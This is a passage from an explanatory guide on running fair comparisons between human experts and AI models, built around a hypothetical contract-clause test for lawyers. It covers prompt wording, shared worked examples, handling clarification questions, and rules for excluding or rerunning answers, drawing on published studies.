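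So the same flawed instructions can lower people's scores more than a model's. If the lawyers' instructions define a shift in liability wrongly, conscientious lawyers will apply the wrong definition and lose points, while a model may fall back on the usual meaning and get the answers right. That wouldn't be evidence that the model understands liability better. The models in this study date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may follow a wrong definition as faithfully as people do. The altered-instruction check described earlier would show whether the company's model does.

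The people's success with irrelevant prompts shouldn't reassure the company either. Webson and colleagues picked sentence pairs that were as easy and unambiguous as possible, and they note that inference may be an unusually natural default. Lawyers given a terse instruction will also fall back on a default, but it will be whatever their last employer counted as a shift in liability, which will differ from lawyer to lawyer. The experiment also compared correct instructions with wrong or missing ones, not clear explanations with muddled ones. To find out how much better instructions help, the company would have to give the terse and full versions to two separate groups of lawyers.

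### How wording moves models

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the formatting of prompts while keeping their meaning the same. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model that Meta released that year, differed by as much as 76 percentage points between formats. Larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions didn't remove the problem. How well a format worked for one model also only weakly predicted how well it worked for another, so any fixed format probably favours some models by accident.

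Recent measurements show much smaller effects. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on an open model, tested three small models on four benchmarks covering science, general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The prompts differed in wording, how detailed the instructions were, where the problem appeared, and answer format. The developers averaged accuracy over eight runs for each prompt, then calculated the standard deviation across prompts, which ranged from 0.31 to 1.91 points depending on the model and benchmark. If the scores were normally distributed, the best and worst of ten prompts would differ by about one point for the most stable combination and about six for the least stable. The report presents the results as a strength of the developers' own model, though all three models were fairly stable.

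Larger models are affected too. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, by roughly 2%. The leading models often score so close together that a difference this small can change their ranking. It could also determine whether a model near the human baseline counts as above or below it.

These tests probably understate how much the task explanation matters in the contract example. Their tasks are standard multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming problems, and models have seen so many of those that they need little explanation. But a model can't learn from its training data how this company treats caps. Rewording a complete explanation might move the model's score by a point or two, while leaving out the ruling on caps could lower it by as much as it would lower the score of a lawyer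 who guessed wrong.

The wording of the questions can also matter more than the wording of the instructions. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on problems about which object is in front of which. Shuffling the order of the statements changed the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting the statements entirely, for instance by turning "in front of" into "behind" and swapping the objects, lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5. The correct answers stayed the same. When the researchers added irrelevant statements for GPT-5-mini, 14.8% of its answers changed from right to wrong and 14.6% changed from wrong to right, so its total score hardly changed.

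*The Wording Effect* (2026) describes a similar problem. Most benchmarks use one phrasing of each question, and another phrasing with the same answer can make a model do better or worse. For example, when a question about the total thickness of four books was reworded in a way that left the answer at 188 mm, Microsoft's Phi-4 replied that there wasn't enough information. The paper proposes reporting the best and worst accuracy across phrasings next to the usual score. A comparison with people would need a further step, because people may also stumble over some phrasings, perhaps different ones. The contract clauses need no rephrasing, since the lawyers and the model should both read the real text. But if the company paraphrases the clauses to hide its suppliers' names, both should read the same paraphrase.

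Another common adjustment is to give the model a persona, often by telling it to act as an expert or as a human participant. In their puzzle study, Wang and colleagues tested whether telling GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash to act as a human participant, instead of using a plain prompt, would bring their choices among the correct answers closer to people's. They measured the distance on a scale from 0, where the model chose each answer as often as people did, to 1, where their choices didn't overlap. With the plain prompt and a low reasoning setting, the distance was 0.54 for GPT, 0.46 for Gemini and 0.45 for Claude. The persona brought GPT slightly closer to people at a higher reasoning setting, but it had no consistent effect across models.

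This result doesn't show whether a persona improves accuracy. At least 98% of the models' answers were valid under every prompt, which left little room for improvement, and the researchers compared only the correct answers. It does suggest that telling a model to behave like a person is a weak substitute for giving it the same information and conditions as people. Other changes to the presentation had more effect. When the researchers highlighted some squares on a puzzle board or mirrored the board, the models' choices shifted strongly, even though the set of correct answers stayed the same. People's choices shifted less with highlighting and changed little with mirroring. However, the previous puzzle influenced people more than it influenced the models.

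### The answer options are part of the explanation

The question asked and the answers allowed can change a conclusion about people, as an argument about image recognition shows. It concerns the patterns mentioned earlier that vision systems label as familiar objects. The researchers who generated these patterns had described them as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) had people choose from labels on the machine's list. They told online participants that a machine can name what a picture shows but sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess which label it had given. Participants chose the machine's label over a random one from the set 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a harder version with all 48 labels to choose from, 88% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance.

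Guessing what a machine would say is a different task from saying what a picture shows. So Zhou and Firestone repeated the 48-label experiment with the question "What is this?" and asked participants to pick the label they would choose themselves. The new wording made almost no difference, and 90% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. They concluded that people's intuitions are a good guide to how machines classify such images, and that people and machines may have more in common than the images had suggested.

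Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and disagreed, mainly with how Zhou and Firestone had counted agreement. Someone guessing among 48 labels for 48 images would match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who matched it at least twice as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who matched it exactly once. By that method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would agree with it. When agreement is measured directly, the average participant matched the machine on about 10% of the images under either wording. This is real agreement, since chance is 2%, but none of the 335 participants matched the machine on half the images or more.

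Dujmović and colleagues then gave 200 new participants four possible labels for each of ten of the images. Half the participants chose between the machine's label and three random ones, and agreed with the machine 49.8% of the time, where chance is 25%. The other half chose between the machine's label and three that shared visible features with the image, and agreed only 28.5% of the time. For example, the machine had labelled an image with a glowing orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Changing the three alternatives therefore reduced agreement by 21 points, whereas asking participants to label the images themselves instead of guessing the machine's label had reduced it by less than one point.

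The researchers chose the alternatives because people might find them plausible, which made the test hard for people by design. Zhou and Firestone had also tried a harder alternative, the machine's own second choice, and people still preferred its first choice 62% of the time. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the second choice isn't a demanding alternative, because the machine was more than 99% confident in its first. They also generated new patterns that fooled a machine, and people agreed with the machine about these no more often than chance. I think they are right that the similarity between people and machines is weak and depends heavily on the images and the options. But Zhou and Firestone were right that comparing people's free descriptions with a machine's forced choice exaggerated the difference between them.

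The contract company would face the same problem if it replaced yes or no with a list of labels such as "cap", "indemnity", "insurance" and "none of these". The wrong labels would affect both scores. If the company chose them from the lawyers' common errors, the list would be harder for the lawyers than for the model, and if it chose them from the model's errors, the list would favour the lawyers. The company should therefore take the labels from the specification before anyone has looked at either side's answers, and give both sides the same list.

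## Give worked examples to both sides

A solver with a full task explanation still has to match the rules to real cases. Under the contract company's instructions, a cap on damages counts as shifting liability if it applies to one party. In an actual contract, that cap may be half a sentence in a paragraph about late delivery, limiting "the Supplier's aggregate liability" to last year's fees. A sample clause like this, printed with its answer, shows how the rule applies, but it helps only the side that receives it.

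### What an example adds to the instructions

The simplest use of an example is to show the answer format. The company's script requires a final line containing only "yes" or "no", and a model that has seen two sample answers will usually end its own the same way. This doesn't help lawyers who click one of two buttons. If they had to copy out the words that shift liability, though, an example would show them whether to copy a phrase or the whole sentence.

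Examples also show where the boundary between the labels lies. The company could print these two clauses next to each other:

> The Supplier's total liability under this agreement shall not exceed the fees paid. *Yes.*
>
> Neither party's total liability under this agreement shall exceed the fees paid. *No.*

The wording is almost the same, so the answer must depend on whom the cap protects. The written rule also includes this, but a lawyer who reads it quickly may not notice that "neither party" is the key phrase.

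Examples can also show what the tester wants. If the wording alone settles every sample clause, a lawyer can tell that she isn't being asked how a court would treat the clauses. Models probably pick up similar cues from examples, separately from the answers. Webson and colleagues, who tested people with flawed instructions, cite work by Min and colleagues in which models performed surprisingly well even though the researchers had corrupted the answers in the examples.

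Webson and colleagues also ran a small pilot study on what people learn from examples. Undergraduates judged 32 sentence pairs, and each student kept the same instruction throughout. Eight of them found out after each answer whether it was right. The researchers always marked answers by the inference task from their main study, even if the instruction asked for something else.

One student's instruction was to judge whether the first text could be paraphrased as the second. The student began by judging paraphrases, then switched to checking whether the second sentence was true given the first, and later wrote that the feedback had shown that "comprehensiveness is not a factor". The two tasks differ because an inference, unlike a paraphrase, doesn't have to cover everything in the first text. Without feedback, the same instruction led to paraphrase judgements and a much lower score on the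 inference task.

Feedback helped less when the instruction asked whether the second sentence was grammatical. One student eventually worked out the real task. Another couldn't settle on an interpretation and relied on a mixture of grammar, factual content and "gut reaction".

The pilot shows that some people can recover from a bad instruction, but with eight students spread over five instructions, it is too small to estimate how often they do. The researchers stopped there because having someone answer 32 items in one sitting is expensive.

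Even so, it suggests that examples can hide a mistake in the task explanation. If only the model gets correctly answered examples, it may learn from them to ignore a wrong rule that the lawyers follow as written.

### Choosing the examples

The company needs enough examples to cover the rulings that are hard to apply from a written description alone. That might be six or eight: the two caps above, a promise to cover the other party's losses next to a bare duty to buy insurance, and a few clauses where the relevant sentence is hard to find. A lawyer will probably start skimming after ten or so, but a model can process fifty. If the engineer gives the model fifty, she should check that they contain no ruling missing from the lawyers' set.

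A large difference in the number of worked examples can change which side scores higher. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) estimated a human baseline for GLUE, a collection of nine English-language tasks that preceded SuperGLUE. For each task, crowdworkers read brief instructions and labelled 20 practice items, with a button that revealed the correct answers. They needed to get 65% right to continue, a threshold Nangia and Bowman kept low because workers could change their answers after seeing the correct ones. The majority vote of five workers averaged 87.1 across the tasks, while BigBird, the best model at the time, averaged 83.9.

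But the workers did much worse than the models on one task, deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. BigBird and an earlier model, BERT, beat them by more than 12 points on F1, a score that penalizes both missed matches and false alarms. The workers had seen 20 examples, while the models had trained on 364,000. Nangia and Bowman also struggled to write short instructions that matched the official labels, because they had no access to the material used to create the dataset. When nobody can state the rule behind a set of labels, people and models can only learn it from examples, and 20 are probably too few.

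They tested this explanation by training BERT on less data. With 5,000 examples it still did slightly better than the workers on the Quora task, but with 1,000 it did worse. They also compared BERT with the workers on only the question pairs where all five workers agreed, which should remove many of the pairs the instructions left unclear. BERT's lead shrank from 12.6 points to 3.9. Pairs that everyone agrees on are also easier, but BERT was scored on the same pairs, so the smaller lead suggests that unclear instructions had lowered the workers' scores.

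Training a model on thousands of examples is retraining, which goes beyond elicitation. But models like BERT couldn't follow written instructions and learned what the task was through training. Nangia and Bowman's experiment is therefore an early attempt to match what the two sides knew about the task, though even their smallest training set had 500 examples, 25 times as many as the workers' practice set.

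Giving both sides the same examples is easy to check, and the company should start with a shared set that covers the rulings in its specification. But the engineer usually finds good examples by reading the model's mistakes, and the lawyers may make different mistakes. The model might confuse insurance duties with promises to cover losses, while the lawyers get those right but misjudge caps. If the engineer adds three examples to fix the model's errors, her colleague should add three for the pilot lawyers' errors.

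All of these examples should come from development items, and none should share a template with a test clause. Suppliers reuse their contracts, so a solver could get the test clause right by matching the wording. Also, if half the examples are "yes" but only a fifth of the test clauses are, both sides may report too many shifts in liability. The simplest remedy is to tell them that the examples don't reflect the proportions in the test.

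**Explanations or bare answers.** If an example marks a mutual cap only "no", the solver has to guess whether the reason was the mutuality, the amount or something else in the clause. "No, because the cap protects both parties equally" gives the reason. Engineers often write reasoning into a model's examples so that it works step by step, and that reasoning can include rulings that the lawyers never see. Whoever compares the two task explanations should therefore also check the examples. If the reasons help the model, the lawyers should get them too.

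People can read worked examples with the answers filled in, or try each one before seeing the answer. *SuperGLUE* (2019) had workers check each practice answer against the correct one before they started on the real items. Answering first is better for people, because someone who misreads a rule can agree with a printed answer without noticing the mistake. Models usually get the examples and answers together in the prompt. An engineer could let the model attempt each example before it sees the answer, but the information is the same either way, so the comparison is still reasonable without this step.

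If feedback continues after practice ends, each test item becomes a worked example for the items after it. If the lawyers learn the right answer after each clause, the model should also have the earlier clauses and their answers in its context. Otherwise, by clause 150, the lawyers will have seen 149 more examples than the model. For a test like the company's, it is simpler to stop feedback to both sides when the test clauses begin.

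The model's prompt includes the examples every time it judges a clause, so they are as available for clause 160 as for clause 1. A lawyer who saw them only on an opening page has to remember them for the rest of the session. The company can fix this by keeping the examples on the screen or giving each lawyer a printed sheet. This step is easy to forget because the web form looks complete without the examples.

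### The dispute over nested sentences

A dispute about grammar shows how much a few examples can change a comparison. It concerns sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", in which one subject and its verb ("the man … holds") come between another subject and its verb ("the keys … are"). To choose the right verb forms, a reader has to keep track of both subjects. Many linguists regard the ability to handle such nesting as central to human language.

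In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They gave each model sentences up to a verb, with no instructions or examples, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the correct and incorrect forms, such as "holds" and "hold". The models made almost no errors on the inner verb in sentences such as "The keys that the man holds". When a phrase such as "near the cabinets" came before that verb, all four did worse than chance in one condition, where a singular inner subject stood between two plural nouns, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds". The models tended to choose "hold".

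The human results came from an earlier study by Lakretz and other colleagues, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), in which 61 Italian psychology students looked for errors in Italian sentences. The students knew in advance that some sentences would contain an error of grammar or meaning, and they practised on 40 sentences at the start of each of two sessions. After every trial, in both practice and test, they saw whether they had been right. They did only marginally better than chance on the inner verb of the longer sentences (p = 0.028).

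The students had instructions, 80 practice sentences and feedback on 540 more, while the models had none of these. Andrew Lampinen pointed this out and repeated the test on Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind, with a few example sentences in the prompt. According to Millière and Rathkopf, Chinchilla then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any the students had seen. They treat the missing context as an auxiliary demand on the models.

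Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reports that Lampinen tested 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Chinchilla, using prompts with either two or eight examples. With two examples, the smaller version at least matched people and did better than them on the more complex sentences, while the larger one beat them on almost every kind of sentence. Both versions improved significantly with eight examples. The two-example prompt contained less information than the students' instructions, so extra help for the model can't explain Lampinen's result.

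The exchange shows that the models' failure without examples was poor evidence that language models can't handle nesting. It also undermines the contrast with people in the 2021 paper's title, at least as a claim about language models in general. Lakretz and colleagues were still right about how GPT-2 behaved in their test.

It is less clear how much of the change came from the examples, because Chinchilla is much larger than GPT-2 and might have done better even without them. The improvement from two examples to eight is better evidence that examples matter, since it compares each version of Chinchilla with itself.

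It is also unclear what the model learned from the examples. There was no answer format to learn, because the test only compared the probabilities of two verb forms. The examples may have shown the model what sort of text to continue. Webson and colleagues summarise Lampinen's argument that a language model has learned to continue all sorts of writing, so without context a test question might lead it to produce a blank line for someone to fill in, or a joke about the question. Two elaborate, correct sentences make a third such sentence more likely. But a model could also score better by copying the pattern of the examples, and accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations.

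The dispute also doesn't settle whether models are better than people at this. The students read one word every half second and couldn't go back, while a model has the whole sentence available when it predicts the verb. Lappin mentions an argument by Oh and Linzen that models surpass people on such tasks because they have perfect access to earlier words, whereas human memory is limited. A balanced study would use the same language for both sides, let people reread the sentence, and give both the same examples. The students scored only marginally above chance, and might do considerably better under those conditions.

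### When examples mislead

More examples don't always help. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, studied phrases such as "fake concert", in which the adjective may or may not cancel the noun. Each of 56 short stories made clear whether it did. In one, a band invents a concert for its tax returns, so the fake concert isn't a concert. In another, a political party disguises a fundraiser as a concert, but a real band plays, so it is a concert. Models answered on a five-point scale from "Definitely not" to "Definitely yes".

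The models got five worked examples, one for each point on the scale, while people saw three during their training phase, too few to illustrate every answer. Ross and colleagues considered this comparable. They then removed the examples from the models' prompts to measure their effect. Four of the seven models trained to follow instructions lost between 3 and 14 points of accuracy, and the other three gained between 6 and 9. Size didn't predict whether a model gained or lost accuracy, since Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters did worse without the examples and Qwen 2 with 72 billion did better.

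With only 56 stories, a loss of 3 points is about two stories and a gain of 9 is about five. The results for individual models could easily differ on another set of stories, but they still make it hard to assume that examples are harmless.

Ross and colleagues suspect that the examples differed slightly from what the test asked. The test always repeated the noun, as in "is the fake concert still a concert?", but some examples asked whether a wooden pear was still edible or a small ladder still useful. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 without instruction training gained 38 points without the examples. One example had the answer "Unsure", and with it in the prompt the model answered "Unsure" for many stories, which the scoring always counted as wrong. Without that example, the model gave that answer far less often.

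The contract company can avoid both problems. Its examples should use the same question as the test, not a related one such as whether a clause is enforceable. They should also leave out any answer that the scoring rule always penalises. If the rule never accepts "it depends", a sample clause with that answer will lower scores on both sides.

Strong models may also no longer need examples to reason well. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) compared prompts containing worked examples of step-by-step reasoning with prompts that only asked the model to reason step by step. The examples did not improve the reasoning of strong recent models, and mainly got them to answer in the expected format. Even examples made from the answers of more advanced models, such as DeepSeek-R1, did not help, because the tested models tended to ignore the reasoning in them. Weaker models may still benefit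 from examples.

Models have improved since then, so the strongest ones in 2026 probably need such demonstrations even less. But those demonstrations show how to reason, while the pair of cap clauses shows where the company draws the line on caps. A strong model might still gain from the pair, especially if the written rule is ambiguous. The engineer can run the development clauses with and without the examples and keep whichever version scores higher.

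The lawyers should get examples even if the model does just as well without them. Examples show both sides what counts as a correct answer, and people may need one to understand a requirement that a model can follow from a single sentence. Dropping the examples on both sides for symmetry would lower the lawyers' scores and leave the model's unchanged.

### Levelling down

When researchers can't give one side the help that the other would normally get, they sometimes withhold it from both. Branstetter, DeLong and colleagues did this in *Recognition of Frequency Modulated Whistle-Like Sounds by a Bottlenose Dolphin* (2016), which compared 30 people with one dolphin. The dolphin had learned to touch a rope, a bottle or a ball, depending on which of three whistle-like sounds she heard. The researchers then changed the loudness, length and pitch of the sounds to see whether she still recognised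 them.

Nobody can explain this task to a dolphin in words, so the researchers told the people only that they would match sounds to pictures, point to their answers and hear whether they were correct. The people had to learn by trial and error which sound went with which picture. The dolphin had a counterpart to this introduction, because she had done matching tasks before and knew how they worked.

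People still recognised the sounds after a shift of half an octave up or down, but the dolphin mostly didn't. Withholding the explanation makes this difference easier to interpret, because telling people to listen for the shape of the sound and ignore its pitch would have given them the ability the researchers were testing. Withholding it also hardly hurt people's performance, since they chose the right picture 99% of the time by the end of the training.

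The dolphin still had far more practice than the people, who trained for about three minutes. She had 109 days of formal training and then took part in another experiment with the same sounds. Long practice at a single pitch might have tied her more closely to that pitch, so the difference in results may partly reflect how she learned.

Levelling down suits the dolphin study because the task was simple enough to discover without words and researchers couldn't explain it to the dolphins in words. With the contract clauses, lawyers who had to infer the policy on caps from feedback of "correct" or "incorrect" would spend much of the session guessing, and the model can read the rule as easily as they can. The company should give both sides the rule and the examples.

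## Handle questions and misunderstandings on both sides

A rule and a few examples won't settle every clause, and people and models find out about the gaps in different ways. Suppose the contract test includes this one:

> The Supplier's total liability shall not exceed £50,000. The Customer's total liability shall not exceed £500,000.

The company's rule covers caps on one party and equal caps on both, but this clause caps both parties unequally. The answer key has "yes" because the supplier's cap is a tenth of the customer's. Solvers can learn this only through clarification, meaning that someone answers a question about the task or corrects a misunderstanding.

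### How each side learns the intended reading

A lawyer who takes the test in the company's office can ask the person running it, but only if she notices the gap. Her colleague may feel sure that the clause protects both parties and click "no" without asking. A freelancer who takes the test at home may have nobody to ask.

A comprehension check, such as the quiz on the rules in the ARC study by LeGris and colleagues, can catch people who misread a rule without realizing it. But a quiz catches the mistake about unequal caps only if it includes a question about the caps, and in that case the company already knew they were unequal.

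The model usually asks no questions. In an ordinary run it gets each clause once and a script reads the reply, so the script would treat a question as an unreadable answer. The engineer finds misunderstandings by reading the model's errors on the development clauses, so the model doesn't have to notice that anything was unclear. When she finds "No, because the cap applies to both parties", she adds a sentence to the prompt to correct the misunderstanding.

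Her correction also applies to every clause, because she reruns the model from the beginning. A lawyer who asks a question halfway through the test has already answered 100 of the 200 clauses, and the other lawyers don't hear the reply. Suppose ten clauses, spread evenly through the test, have unequal caps. The extra sentence in the prompt can then raise the model's score by five points. The reply can raise that lawyer's score by at most 2.5 points, and the average score of twenty lawyers by about an eighth of a point.

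### Pilot both sides on the same clauses

The lawyers need something like the engineer's first run, which a pilot can provide. Cowley and colleagues recommend small pilots to test whether people understand the task, whether it is as demanding as the researchers expected, whether the pay is fair, and whether there are technical problems. The company should run its pilot on both sides at once, perhaps by giving the same 40 development clauses to the model and to five lawyers who won't take the final test. Members of the research team shouldn't stand in for the lawyers. Cowley and colleagues exclude team members from the human group because they have fixed ideas about how to do the task.

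Everyone in the pilot should give a one-sentence reason for each answer, because a lawyer can apply the wrong rule and still get a clause right.

Recordings can also show problems that scores don't. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, hired professionals to do the same computer tasks as the models and recorded their screens. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers watched 50 of the recordings. On tasks of five to fifteen minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. *Human Agent*, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that lets people take the same tests as models, records their terminal sessions by default.

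The company should then log every misunderstanding from either side. The log might look like this:

| Misunderstanding | Who | How it came up | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated unequal caps as equal | The model and two lawyers | Their reasons | Add to both texts that unequal caps count |
| Didn't know whether a fee for late delivery counts | One lawyer | She asked | Add a ruling to both texts |
| Judged whether a court would enforce the clause | Three lawyers | Their reasons | Tell both sides to ignore enforceability |
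| Overlooked the last sentence of a long clause | The model | A wrong answer | None, because the rule was clear |

Every fix goes into the specification and from there into both texts, even if only one side made the mistake. Because the three lawyers were confused about enforceability, the model's prompt gets one more sentence, which may prevent a mistake the model would have made on other clauses. No ruling would have prevented the mistake in the last entry, but the engineer may still want to tell the model to read to the end of each clause. If she does, the lawyers should get the same advice.

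The log should also show whether the solver noticed the problem. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI agents that research a question and write a report, classifies responses to vague requests by whether the agent asks a question, states an assumption and goes ahead, or shows no sign of having noticed the vagueness. The same labels work for lawyers. Unnoticed misunderstandings need the most attention, since they won't come up as questions in the final test either.

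One round probably isn't enough, because a new ruling can create a new ambiguity. For open-ended questions that take a few hundred words to answer, AISI says it typically goes through two or three rounds in which people, AI systems or both answer the questions, and its staff then revise the questions and marking guidance together. If graders struggle to mark an answer, the guidance probably needs work. The question and guidance also have to agree. For example, if a correct answer must mention two items from a list of five, the question has to ask for two.

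The company should have both lawyers and the model answer the draft questions in every round. If only models answer them, the revisions clear up what confused the models and adapt the grading guidance to how models phrase correct answers. The experts who provide the human baseline then see the questions for the first time in the final test.

The company could also use the log to build the comprehension check, picking six clauses like those that people or the model misread in the pilot. A lawyer who gets one wrong would see the ruling and then try another clause of the same kind. Because the quiz shows the answers, its clauses are also worked examples, so the model's prompt should include them.

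### Questions during the test

Some lawyers will still have questions once the wording is final. If the person running the test improvises the replies, some lawyers will get more help than others, and the model will get none. The company can avoid this by answering no questions or by replying only from a fixed answer sheet. For 200 short clauses, answering none is simplest, and the company can tell both sides to apply the written rules as well as they can.

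An answer sheet makes more sense for long projects, where nobody can foresee every gap and asking the client is part of the job. But people and models ask only about gaps they notice. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) tested this with 48 computer tasks, such as setting access permissions on a folder. Each task had six incomplete versions, in which the goal, the background information or a restriction was either vague or missing. Five models attempted the complete and incomplete versions in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

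The models succeeded in 76.5% of runs on the complete tasks but in only 12.5% when the goal was missing. Models that asked questions got no reply. To estimate the effect of replies, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the model had asked a question with the same model's average on the complete task, in the same harness. This raised success with a missing goal to 36.6%. The estimate assumes that the reply would have supplied everything that was missing and that the model would have made full use of it, so it probably overstates the benefit of answering the questions the models did ask. But models might ask more often if they knew someone would reply.

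Answering the models' questions would have helped much less when the missing information was a restriction. The models finished 77.5% of those tasks, about as many as when they had the full information, but none of the runs counted as a success because the models had broken rules that nobody had told them about. The estimated gain from asking was only about three points. Like the lawyer who clicks "no", a model can finish the work without suspecting that a rule is missing, so letting it ask questions is a poor substitute for writing the rules down.

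The harness also affected how often models asked for clarification. With one of the four harnesses, they asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% with the others. So if a model doesn't ask for clarification, the harness may be the reason.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how models perform when they can ask questions and get replies. They had GPT-4o shorten 500 reports of real software problems, which removed much of the detail. GPT-4o also played the user, with access to the full report. If it didn't have the information to answer a question, it had to reply "I don't have that information". Most models rarely asked anything unless the prompt required it. When they did ask, they solved up to 74% more problems than with the shortened report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it had with the full report, and Llama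 3.1 70B reached 54%.

These are older models, but the low rates of asking in *AM-Bench* suggest that newer ones also need to be told that they may ask. A company that lets lawyers ask questions should tell the model in its prompt that it may ask too, and give it a way to send a question and get a reply.

The simulated user is a good pattern for an answer sheet, except that it had access to the list of files the model had to edit as well as the full report. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved about 60% of the problems where it obtained those locations and 38% of the others. The two groups contained different problems, so the locations may not explain the whole difference, but finding the right file is part of the work. An answer sheet for the contract test should contain only the facts and rulings in the specification, so that a solver can't get help with the task itself by asking a lot of questions.

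Both sides should also have the same limit on questions. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), coding agents had to ask a simulated user all their questions before they started work. The researchers found that extra questions can take up the user's time without improving the result, because irrelevant replies offset whatever the agent gains. For a long task, the fairest arrangement is to let both sides question the same simulated user, as in *AppSci-Bench*.

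### When only one side could consult someone

Many comparisons take their human baseline from work that people did earlier, under conditions the researchers didn't control. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects, such as floor plans, product animations and browser games, most of which clients had paid for. The freelancers supplied the brief and the finished work, and half of the projects had taken them more than 11.5 hours. The AI agents got the brief, the input files and a prompt that included "Do not ask any questions."

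Mazeika and colleagues left out work that inherently requires contact with the client, such as tutoring. They also checked that each brief was sufficient, and asked the freelancers for clarification or missing files when needed. They don't report whether the freelancers consulted their clients during the original jobs, though exchanging a few messages would be normal on projects of this length. If a client had asked for a warmer colour scheme by message, the agent would know about it only if the request was in the brief. Reviewers then compared the agent's work with the freelancer's.

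This possible advantage for people can't explain much of the result. The best agent matched the freelancers on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and many of the failures had nothing to do with the client's wishes. About 18% of the agents' deliverables had corrupted files, and some videos lasted eight seconds when the brief asked for eight minutes. The advantage will matter more as the agents' work gets closer to the freelancers' in quality, because details that the client settled by message could then decide more comparisons.

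In METR's human baselines, professionals worked in the same computing environment as the models, with bonuses for finishing and for being faster than others. METR's description of the baselines covers the recordings and payments but includes no rule about asking for help. In a small experiment, METR also compared the contractors with the staff who maintained one of its own code repositories, using five recent problems from that repository. The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long, which suggests that help might make a large difference.

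The description of one problem was a single sentence about a statistical procedure that didn't reweight the data. A maintainer fixed it in 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 minutes on a fix that still needed changes. A colleague could have answered some of the contractors' questions in a minute, such as what a particular tool was. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of the code. With only a handful of problems, the size of the gap between maintainers and contractors is uncertain, and much of it must come from the maintainers' familiarity with the code rather than from missing clarification. Still, the same answer sheet might have helped the contractors and the models with different things.

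### Rules for removing and repeating answers

Researchers also deal with misunderstandings after the test, when they decide which answers to count. Some people who fail an attention check have misread the instructions, so dropping everyone who fails makes it look as if all the participants understood. If researchers rerun the model whenever the script can't read its answer, the model gets a second chance to follow the answer format.

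Suppose that 20 lawyers take the contract test. Seventeen average 84%, and the other three click through without reading and get 50%. The average for all 20 is 78.9%, and it rises to 84% if the company drops the three. The model gets 156 of the 200 clauses right and 32 wrong, and gives 12 answers that the script can't read. Its score is 78% if those 12 count as wrong. If the company reruns them and ten come out right, the score rises to 83%. Excluding the 12 clauses also gives 83% (156 out of 188).

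| What the company does | Lawyers | Model | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts everything | 78.9% | 78.0% | Lawyers, by 0.9 points |
| Drops the inattentive lawyers | 84.0% | 78.0% | Lawyers, by 6.0 points |
| Reruns the unreadable answers | 78.9% | 83.0% | Model, by 4.1 points |
| Does both | 84.0% | 83.0% | Lawyers, by 1.0 point |

The company can therefore change the winner without altering the test, and each removal looks reasonable by itself.

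Cowley and colleagues consider it essential to screen out careless online workers. They suggest admitting only workers with a good record on earlier tasks, and adding attention checks and "gold standard" items that are easy or have a clear answer. In their own study of how people learn to recognise new objects, such items made up a tenth of the trials. They analysed 134 participants after quality checks but don't report how many they removed, so readers can't tell how much the checks raised the human score.

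An attention check must use only items that any attentive person would get right. If the company used the clause with unequal caps as a check, it would drop the lawyers who had misunderstood the rule, and perhaps some who were just worse at the task.

METR's (2024) example guidelines separate a model's real limitations from "spurious" failures, which evaluators can easily fix. These include formatting errors, refusals, software bugs and requests for clarification when no human is there to reply. The evaluator may correct the problem and run the task again, patch the failure and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. Unclear instructions count as a bug in the task if the model interpreted them reasonably and scored badly as a result.

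METR wrote its guidelines for safety testing, where underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it, so it specifies that decisions about reruns shouldn't lower the score. It also describes its recommendations as informed guesses. In a comparison with people, the same generosity would have to apply to them. A lawyer who answered "no" to the question about unequal caps before anyone had written a ruling also interpreted it reasonably, and should get the point if the model does.

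Scoring only attempted questions can favour models over people. AISI reports the share of correct answers both among all questions and among those the model tried to answer, which helps to show whether a model is failing or refusing. But when AISI paid people a base rate per answer and a bonus for correct ones, some typed a brief wrong answer to a hard question just to get to the next one. Those answers would count as attempts and lower people's scores on attempted questions, while a model's refusals would be left out of its score.

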